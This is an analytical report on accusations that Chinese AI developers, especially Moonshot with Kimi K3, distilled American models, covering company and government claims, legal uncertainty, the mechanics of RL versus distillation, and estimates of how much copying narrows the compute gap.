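When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed that the model matched leading Western models such as Claude Fable 5. Accusations of distillation followed immediately, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 that summer, and the agencies repeated the accusation in September.

OpenAI added its own accusation on 30 September, attributing a "core cluster" of suspicious activity to people working for Moonshot. It says it isn't clear whether all the activity was connected. The users exploited a flaw, which OpenAI has since fixed, that let them see reasoning OpenAI meant to hide. OpenAI noticed a small amount of suspicious activity on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI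 says it fully stopped the operation.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. The company said it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is reasonable, since details of how it identified the users would help others avoid detection, but it also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from judging the claim.

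The 16,000 prompts average four per user, so no single account would have looked unusual. Bespoke-Stratos used a similar number of traces, 17,000, to make a 32-billion-parameter model much better at competition mathematics. More importantly, critics were already accusing Moonshot of distilling K3 by 22 July, so the peak OpenAI describes came after K3's release and can't have contributed to it. If Moonshot was responsible, it was collecting data for a later model. The case that K3 itself learned from American models rests on the claims about Fable 5.

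### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the best evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models comes from their own publications. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from 17 November, describes a review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents.

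In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller Qwen models on it. In a third paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used plans written by GPT-4o to train a small model to coordinate several AI agents.

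In these cases, the researchers themselves say they trained on the outputs. However, the projects were small, and 10,750 examples are far fewer than the tens of millions of exchanges that Anthropic alleges. A paper that adapts a published Qwen model also doesn't show what Alibaba trains its flagship model on. The documents show that the practice is ordinary and open in Chinese research, and Reuters found that it has since spread into industry.

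According to the review, Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to copy American models. A company could follow this guidance by distilling its own large model into a small one.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious interest in its answer.

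Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to a later Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is true, Z.AI depended on American outputs enough that losing access to some of them helped delay a model. This comes closer to showing that distillation affected a model than anything in the official accusations.

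But the explanation comes from a single anonymous person, and foreign obstruction is a convenient excuse for a late product. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, and training runs for models that large often fall behind schedule for other reasons. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design makes GLM-5.4 as good as models three or four times its size.

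### Does a model's style reveal its teacher?

People who suspect distillation often point to the way a model writes. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Others compare the words and phrases that models use most and group similar models together.

A resemblance like this has several possible causes. By 2024 the web contained a lot of text by ChatGPT, so a model could pick up ChatGPT's style, and even its name, from ordinary pretraining. DeepSeek gives this explanation for the OpenAI text in its own data. Two developers may also have bought data from the same supplier.

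A model calling itself ChatGPT is only weak evidence that its developer deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers if ordinary web training often has the same effect. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of models deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers would sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and so would 60% of models trained only on recent web text. Someone who initially thought deliberate copying was as likely as not should raise the probability from 50% to only 60% after seeing a model do this, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6.

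A similar style is also weak evidence of similar ability. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but did no better on general tests. A model could therefore closely resemble a rival because it was trained on the rival's outputs, yet have gained little ability from them.

A developer whose model writes in a different style from a rival's could still have trained on the rival's outputs. It could have had its own model rewrite the reasoning in those outputs, much as Wang did with Fable 5's, to keep the useful content without the rival's style.

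More specific marks would be better evidence. For example, a provider could give suspicious accounts an unusual but harmless wording that appears nowhere else, then check whether a rival's next model tends to use it. If so, web text could not be the explanation. Anthropic's February report contains no test of the accused companies' models, so its case rests entirely on activity it observed on its own systems.

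### The replies

China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July by urging the United States to stop "smearing" Chinese AI companies and threatening them with sanctions. It added that many American AI companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026).

The ministry went further the day after the agencies published their advisory. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

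None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company might say nothing on a lawyer's advice or to avoid a dispute between governments.

DeepSeek's one substantial statement came while it was preparing the R1 paper for *Nature*, when it told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The paper's account of the training supports this, because R1-Zero provides another source for the reasoning. The denial covers only OpenAI and reasoning examples, leaving open whether DeepSeek used American models to grade answers, write questions or produce other kinds of training data. It also predates Anthropic's accusations.

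The ministry is right that Americans also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Guha and colleagues, many of them at American universities, used Alibaba's QwQ-32B as their teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues, also mostly in the United States, built their 1,000 examples from the reasoning of a closed American model, Gemini, much as the Shanghai researchers had used o1. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models, arguing that losing them would make American companies less competitive.

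The main difference is that American companies have permission to train on R1's outputs, because DeepSeek's licence explicitly allows it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. The ministry's charge of a double standard is a fair reply to anyone who calls distillation itself theft, and the agencies accept that the technique is legitimate. But the ministry's argument doesn't address the allegation that companies used thousands of false accounts to get outputs they had no permission to use.

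### The unsettled legal position

Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and American law has no clear rule for training on a rival's outputs without permission. The most straightforward legal claim is breach of contract, because customers accept the provider's terms when they open an account. Such a claim would be hard to pursue against a company in China that bought access through a reseller, especially if the accounts were in false names.

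Copyright offers providers less help. US law requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally has no copyright to infringe. American AI companies would also be in an awkward position if they relied on copyright. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

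Trade-secret law fits a model's hidden reasoning better than its ordinary answers. The provider takes steps to keep the reasoning secret, and someone who gets around those protections may have obtained it improperly. But the provider sells the ordinary answers to anyone who pays. A court might therefore treat distillation from the two quite differently, though the allegations often don't distinguish between them.

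US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against any such theft, but made no concrete commitment.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in Congress on 15 April 2026, would require the government to assess these distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. At that point it still needed to pass the full House and Senate and be signed by the president.

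The government can also punish companies without a new law by adding them to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before exporting to them. In June 2026 the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). As the title indicates, the proposed reason was military links rather than distillation. By mid-October the government had listed no company for distillation, and the executive branch had issued no comprehensive new policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

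The strongest measure since then restricts computing power rather than copying. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely.

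## Can a follower match or overtake the model it learns from?

The allegations against Moonshot and the other accused companies, even if all true, don't establish how good a model can become by learning from a rival. Some people who train models think copied reasoning traces mostly give a follower a starting point, and that the large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model trains on its own scored attempts, or rollouts.

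Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that the best models now need large-scale RL, and that most of the compute for RL goes to generating rollouts. A follower can collect millions of Claude's answers, but it can't use them in place of its own model's rollouts.

### Why RL needs the model's own attempts

RL tries to raise the average reward of the answers that the policy itself writes. If π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, and r(y) is the answer's reward, the parameters should move in the direction

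∇J = E [ r(y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over the policy's own answers and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change that makes answer y more probable. If the answers come from another model, μ, the developer has to correct for that by multiplying each term by a weight:

w(y) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

The weight is a product over all the tokens in the answer, so small differences multiply. Even if the policy closely matches the other model, giving every token 99% of the probability that the other model gave it, the weight after 5,000 tokens is 0.99^5000, or about 10^−22, and the answer has almost no effect on training. A follower that has only a rival's text usually can't compute the weight, because it doesn't have the rival's probabilities.

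The follower can train on the rival's correct answers without the weight, but that is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which gives it no feedback on its own mistakes.

Generating rollouts takes a lot of chip time, even though generating a token takes only about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and the chips spend most of that time fetching parameters from memory. For illustration, if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed in training and 3% in generation, generation would take about 77% of the total chip time.

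### What a cold start saves

R1-Zero showed that reinforcement learning can begin without any examples of reasoning, and the compute used to train it gives a rough idea of how much compute such examples can save. With good reasoning traces from elsewhere, DeepSeek could have skipped much of that run, which used about two-thirds of R1's reported post-training compute but less than 4% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

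RL runs are now much larger, so the value of a cold start depends on how much RL compute the developer has. In the curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted, a run with compute C_mid gets half of the possible gain. Suppose a cold start is worth as much as half of C_mid in RL compute. A follower with compute C_mid would then get 69% of the possible gain instead of 50%, while a developer with four times as much would get 95% instead of 94%. So even if copied traces are only a cold start, they help the follower more than a developer with more compute.

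This calculation assumes that the traces move the student along a fixed curve. Experiments suggest that the traces can also raise or lower the level the student reaches through RL.

### RL with and without a distilled start

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in different ways, then trained each version with the same RL. The teacher was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained with RL. They repeated the experiment with a pair of Qwen models that also process images. The table gives average scores on eight text benchmarks and twenty image benchmarks.

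| Preparation | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images, before RL | Images, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

On the text benchmarks, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the best score before RL and the worst score after it. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes, hardly changed the benchmark score before RL, but the score after RL was 7 points higher than with RL alone. The differences on the image benchmarks were much smaller, perhaps because the RL questions were mainly mathematical and the benchmarks were broader.

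Before RL, the unprepared text model and the one prepared by on-policy distillation each solved about 80% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. So the usual explanation for a good cold start, that it lets the student solve more of the problems at least occasionally, doesn't apply here.

Dong and colleagues suspect that SFT left the student with too little uncertainty. They measured uncertainty at words typical of reasoning, where zero means complete certainty. The unprepared text model scored 0.97, the fine-tuned one 0.24 and the on-policy one 1.05. This explanation fits how GRPO works, because GRPO trains a model by comparing its different answers to the same question, and a model with little uncertainty writes similar answers. But the measurement shows only a correlation.

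A follower copying a closed model has to start like the fine-tuned student, because on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which the follower lacks. With an open-weight teacher, it could use on-policy distillation and get the better start. Dong and colleagues equalised only the RL stage, so their comparison leaves out the compute used for preparation, and they tested only one family of models.

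Other evidence is more favorable to training on copied text. When Javaheri and colleagues trained models on the same questions, RL mostly beat distillation, but distillation followed by RL beat both and raised the share of problems the models could solve given many tries. This conflicts with the text results in the table. The two teams used different models and training data, so a method may work well for one student but not for another.

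Researchers disagree even about whether distillation or reinforcement learning (RL) works better alone. DeepSeek's distilled model clearly beat the one it trained with RL alone, but in a similar test by Mistral with a 24-billion-parameter model, the distilled model scored only slightly higher, 60.7 to 58.9, according to *Scale or Reason?*. Both companies distilled from their own stronger models, whose full traces they had.

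The choice of loss also affects how well the student does after RL. Standard on-policy distillation averages over the student's probabilities, whereas a version called forward KL averages over the teacher's, which penalizes the student more for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. In the image experiments, forward KL scored half a point lower than the standard loss before RL but 1.9 points higher after it. A follower that chooses its distillation method by testing the student before RL could therefore choose the wrong one.

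A follower can also get token-level feedback from another version of its own model instead of a rival's. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this method, called on-policy self-distillation, uses 10 to 100 times less compute than RL to reach the same reasoning ability. The range is wide, so it is only a rough guide, but even a saving near the low end would let a follower that loses access to American models do some of this work with little compute.

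### Where a teacher is hard to replace

A follower without a teacher can also make its own cold-start data. It has its model attempt each task many times, fine-tunes it on the successes, and repeats. According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), developers already do something similar between rounds of RL to give the next round a stronger start.

The cost of a successful attempt depends on how often the model succeeds and how long each attempt is. The table estimates the cost of 1,000 successful attempts at the $2.20 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for R1. The success rates and lengths are invented, and the last column assumes a teacher that charges the same price per token and succeeds half the time.

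| Task | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Cost without a teacher | Cost with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 5% | 10,000 | $440 | $44 |
| Much harder mathematics | 0.1% | 10,000 | $22,000 | $44 |
| Long task with tools | 0.1% | 1 million | $2.2 million | $4,400 |

For mathematics, the follower can easily afford to do without the teacher. For long tasks with tools, learning from the teacher saves millions of dollars per 1,000 successes, and a developer needs many sets of that size to cover different kinds of work. The follower could reduce the cost of doing without the teacher by starting with easier tasks, but someone has to design the sequence of tasks.

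Lambert accepts that distillation is most useful for new skills. He writes that a developer without a full training pipeline for some capability can get "massive performance boosts" by distilling from the leading model. In February 2026 he thought Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at working as an agent and therefore a more valuable teacher than earlier versions of Claude. He expected this advantage to fade within months as other models caught up, as had already happened in mathematics.

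CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives copying a much larger role. In its account, a model that has learned from a stronger one solves more RL problems, so it learns from harder examples, and its improved outputs can go into the next model's pretraining. The teacher can also grade RL attempts that a simple program can't check, such as converting an entire codebase to another programming language while keeping every feature. The teacher runs on American chips, which leaves more of the follower's own compute for other work.

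Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests and judge other models' outputs, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. If so, the cold-start argument leaves out a lot. A follower still has to generate its own rollouts, but a stronger model can help choose the tasks and decide which rollouts to reward. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the finding, also says that in its own research distillation gave significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

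A teacher model also replaces human experts in writing and checking training data. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to supply specialists for this work. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, writes in his newsletter Interconnected that China has no comparable industry. One team told him it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. He thinks Chinese companies could build such an industry fairly easily if there were enough demand, so he expects losing access to American models to be only a temporary setback.

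Xu also argues that independent developers such as Moonshot need distillation more than the AI teams inside large companies, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic's figures don't fit this argument well. Anthropic now attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, compared with 23 million to Moonshot. Alibaba is much bigger, but a company with plenty of useful data of its own would have less reason to collect so much.

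CNAS argues that the companies using distillation would be making a remarkable strategic error if it weren't benefiting them. This is reasonable, but it is evidence only that they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. Access to a model costs much less than building one, so even a modest benefit would justify the expense.

### How a student can pass its teacher

Xu writes that a distilled model can never be more capable than its teacher, though he expects resourceful developers to get ahead of the leaders anyway. That limit applies to a student trained only to match its teacher's probabilities. The loss is lowest when the two models agree completely, so a student that reached that minimum would make all of its teacher's mistakes.

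A developer can avoid some of those mistakes by filtering out wrong answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time, and the developer keeps only the correct solutions. A student that learned to write only solutions like those would solve such problems more often than its teacher. But real students learn imperfectly, and when Guha and colleagues tried several ways of discarding bad answers, none made a significant difference to their 7-billion-parameter student. Filtering probably matters more for a student that is already close to its teacher in ability.

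DeepSeek's Dev3, an intermediate version of R1, learned from the filtered answers of an earlier version, Dev2, and beat it on all five benchmarks that DeepSeek reported for both. After further RL, R1 beat Dev3 on all five too. Dev3 was the same size as Dev2, so it didn't have to fit its teacher's abilities into a smaller model.

A student can also learn from several teachers. If two teachers each solve 70% of a set of problems and their failures are unrelated, between them they solve 91%. A developer that can check the answers can train the student on correct solutions to all of those problems. The gain would be smaller in practice because models tend to fail on the same problems.

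Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude family, which has a large model called Opus and a smaller one called Sonnet. He recalls a time, probably around Sonnet 3.5, when Sonnet was the better model, and attributes much of its strength to distillation from internal versions of Opus. He argues that if learning from American models kept a Chinese model from ever passing the American frontier, then Sonnet could never have beaten Opus either.

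The Sonnet example doesn't establish that a model can overtake its teacher, because Sonnet may have learned from a newer Opus that Anthropic hadn't released and beaten only the Opus on sale. Lambert himself says that leading developers keep some models private to generate training data. A follower can't copy those models, so it has to make up the difference with its own work.

Overtaking the model it learned from is also much easier for a follower than overtaking the best current model. A follower may learn from a model for months, add its own RL and release something better, but by then the leader has usually released a stronger model. Copying also helps less as the follower gets closer to the frontier, because fewer models can do things that its own can't. Once its model leads in some skill, other models' outputs can't improve that skill further, and the follower has to discover improvements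 itself, as the leader does.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is the most disputed case. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 usually outscored Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but trailed Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. CyberScoop reported that Moonshot said K3's overall performance still trailed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 had therefore passed several models it might have learned from, but not the best ones on sale.

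Outside rankings were similar. In July, Interconnects reported that K3 ranked second on the testing company Vals AI's index, third on Artificial Analysis's, and first on a ranking of how well models build web pages. Lambert concluded that distillation from American models contributed only "to a relatively small degree", if at all. He thinks Moonshot succeeded by solving the same problems as the leading American companies in data, algorithms, model design and training environments.

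A high score alone can't show whether K3 was distilled from another model, because copying and good engineering both raise scores. But distillation can't explain all of K3's ability. Moonshot had to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and training on another model's traces is a poor substitute for knowledge not acquired in pretraining. K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on most tests, so Moonshot must have added something that K3 couldn't have learned from Opus alone.

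Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of drawing on Fable for K3. According to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which he joked would be a Guinness world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

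Xia is right that 15 days is far too short to pretrain such a model, but it is long enough for a last round of fine-tuning. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, according to a commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*. Training it on 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, would take about

6 × 104 billion × 20 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 operations.

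A thousand H100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed would finish in about half a day. Collecting the data and testing the result would take longer, leaving little time for RL. Fable could therefore have helped refine K3 at the end, but it can't have been K3's main teacher unless Moonshot had access to it before 1 July. Xia's reply also doesn't address Kratsios's other claim, that Moonshot had built an internal platform to distill American models on a large scale.

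Anthropic's September report makes a stronger case that Moonshot copied from Opus, which had been on sale for longer. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot, nearly seven times the total Anthropic gave in February. It also says Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period and mostly to Opus, and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Anthropic doesn't say that K3 was one of those models.

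If the exchanges were spread evenly over the three months, about 19 million came before K3's release. At roughly 1,250 tokens of new text each, as in the earlier programming example, they would contain about 24 billion tokens, slightly more than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That is enough to matter for skills such as coding and tool use, if Moonshot collected the data early enough to use it. This also weakens the objection that there was no evidence, though outsiders still can't check Anthropic's records.

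Lambert's conclusion and Anthropic's figures are compatible if Moonshot built a strong model itself and used Claude to speed up particular parts of post-training. That seems the most likely explanation, but it doesn't establish how much Claude contributed. Lambert wrote before Anthropic published the new figures, and "relatively small" could still mean an improvement customers would notice.

K3's weaknesses might be more informative than its average scores. The commenter who gave its active size thought K3 showed Moonshot's skill in post-training, but predicted that it would be less useful than Opus as an agent on tasks that Moonshot couldn't cover thoroughly with RL. Such gaps would probably appear if a model had learned a skill mainly from examples, or if its developer had only enough compute to practise the most valuable tasks. CNAS notes the same difficulty in telling causes apart for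 Chinese models in general. They come closer to American models on SWE-bench Verified than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, which could mean that coding is easier to copy or that their developers care more about it.

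## How much of the compute gap does copying close?

The dispute over Kimi K3 concerns one model, and only Moonshot knows what went into it. We can run a rougher test on followers as a group by comparing how far they trail the leaders with the gap we would expect from their compute. If the actual gap is smaller, copying may be part of the reason.

### How far behind are the followers?

For each major open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the release of its weights and the earlier date when a proprietary model on general sale first matched its score. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. A model's lag is shortest on release day, and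 because no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro by 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days by then.

Using its own index, the ECI, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. It puts the average at four months for the period since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models, including those that are not open-weight, have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That average is longer partly because it includes earlier years, when the gap was wider.

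Lags are longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models from 2026 on hacking tasks. The stronger, GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old Claude model on short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a Claude model nearly seven months old.

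K3 shows how much the answer depends on the method. Most of the figures in this table come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and the 95-day figure is from Raschka.

| How K3's lag is measured | Months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from K3's announcement | 1.5 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, from the release of the weights | 3.1 |
| Provisional ECI score, from the announcement | 4.4 to 5.3 |
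| ECI trend lines for the two countries | 6.1 |
| Time for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview (forecast) | 11 |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI gives more credit for harder benchmarks, and K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The estimates also differ because the 11-month figure is a forecast of when a follower will reach the leader's score, while the others measure how long ago the leader had K3's score. The forecast depends on trends continuing.

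Estimates of R1's lag also differ widely. The 130 days run from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, start from the same date but use benchmarks on which the original R1 was still clearly behind. By their measure, open models did not catch up until DeepSeek released its revised R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

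Benchmarks with public questions also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found open-weight models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, or accidentally on its actual questions. But testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly, so the private benchmarks may somewhat overstate the lag.

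It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before, with Kimi K2.6 passing Claude Opus 4.5 in under five months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Intelligence Index, finds that the lag fell from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks finds that the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues' method would make catching up look faster, because they choose new benchmarks for each era and count an open model as caught up once it matches the era's first leading model, even if the leaders have since moved well ahead.

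Epoch AI notes that Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. A gap can stay the same in months and still widen in ability. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to an average of 8 ECI points, which the frontier would take almost seven months to gain at its long-run rate of 14 points a year. These figures are consistent only if the frontier has recently moved about twice as fast as its trend, or if the two averages rest on somewhat different comparisons.

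### Epoch AI's several-fold estimate

The number of months copying saves depends on its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by "several times" but doesn't close it. That guess is for a model that keeps roughly 95% of its teacher's scores across many fields. Epoch AI thinks the gain could be much larger for a narrow set of skills.

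Epoch AI's first piece of evidence is the Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning. It concludes that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. But it is suspicious of these results because they differ so much between the two benchmarks.

The scores of the ordinary Qwen2.5 models help explain the difference. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scores about 30% and the 32-billion-parameter one about 49%. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student also scored 49%, so distillation raised the score about as much as making the model 4.6 times larger. On MATH, the two ordinary models score about 82% and 84%. If each 4.6-fold increase in size adds only two points, matching the student's 93% would take a model thousands of times larger. That multiple is so large mostly because extra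 pretraining helps little on MATH.

Even the GPQA estimate depends heavily on which measurement of the student is used. It would fall from a 4.6-fold gain to about 1.3-fold with the 33% that Guha and colleagues measured for the same student.

The ordinary Qwen2.5 models are also a poor baseline for the student because they had no long reasoning training. Some of the gain credited to distillation could have come from the follower's own RL. On GPQA, DeepSeek's RL-only version of the 32-billion-parameter model made nearly half of the distilled version's improvement without a teacher. Comparing distillation with the follower's own RL better measures what the follower would lose without copying, and it gives a smaller gain.

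Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developer, Ai2, used distillation but also improved other parts of the training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Distillation could have contributed more if the other open models were also trained on synthetic data from stronger models, because the comparison would leave out whatever both sides gained from that data.

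The last example is the small models that large developers sell. Judging by how fast they run, OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini scored 145.6 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. At its long-run rate, the frontier score rises by that difference in about four months.

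But OpenAI, unlike a rival, can use its teacher model's full output probabilities and hidden reasoning, and can run the teacher on as much text as it wants. Epoch AI mentions that Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, so that the small models learned from as much data as the large one. A rival buying answers through an interface could hardly do that. The mini models are therefore better evidence of how much ability fits in a small model than of how much a rival can extract.

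Epoch AI recognises that the three examples measure different things. One counts pretraining compute, one tokens and one parameters, and it isn't clear how to convert tokens or parameters into a saving in compute. "Several-fold" is a reasonable summary, but it is based mostly on models much smaller than K3.

### Adding copying to the lag formula

The formula for the lag predicted by compute alone was 12 × log(R) / log(G), where R is the compute ratio and G is the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute. Suppose copying multiplies the follower's effective compute by s and does nothing for the leader. The follower then behaves as if the ratio were R/s, so

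lag in months = 12 × log(R / s) / log(G).

With R = 10 and G = 10, the lag is 12 months without copying (s = 1). A threefold gain from copying (s = 3) reduces it to 6.3 months, and a fivefold gain reduces it to 3.6 months. A tenfold gain would eliminate the lag, which Epoch AI thinks is unlikely.

Copying saves 12 × log(s) / log(G) months whatever the value of R, because log(R/s) = log(R) − log(s). A given gain saves fewer months when the frontier moves faster. A threefold gain saves 5.7 months when G is 10, 3.4 months when G is 50 and 2.4 months when G is 250.

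We can also run the formula backwards. If the measured lag is L months, then

s = R / G^(L/12).

For R = G = 10 and a lag of four months, s is 10 / 10^(1/3), or about 4.6, which agrees well with Epoch AI's several-fold estimate. The table shows how much s depends on the other inputs when R is fixed at 10. Three months is roughly the current lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, four is Epoch AI's average for open-weight models in 2026, seven is its average for Chinese models since 2023, and nine is the middle of the range on private benchmarks.

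| Measured lag | G = 10 | G = 50 | G = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 months | 4.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 9 months | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Epoch AI's central estimates imply a G of 50, which leaves a factor of 2.7 to explain under the four-month lag and nothing under the seven-month lag. A factor below 1 means that the follower is further behind than its compute predicts. If the private benchmarks are right and the frontier is moving fast, there is no unexplained closeness to attribute to copying.

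Every entry is proportional to R. For a follower with a twentieth of the leader's compute, the 4.6 becomes 9.3 and the 2.7 becomes 5.4. With a seventh, they fall to 3.2 and 1.9. The estimate of copying's effect is therefore no more reliable than the estimate of the compute gap, which is particularly uncertain for large companies such as Alibaba, whose AI spending is hard to separate from their other spending.

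### Why the leftover factor is not a measure of copying

In the formula, s includes every factor that brings the follower closer than R and G predict. Copying is one possible factor, and others may be as large.

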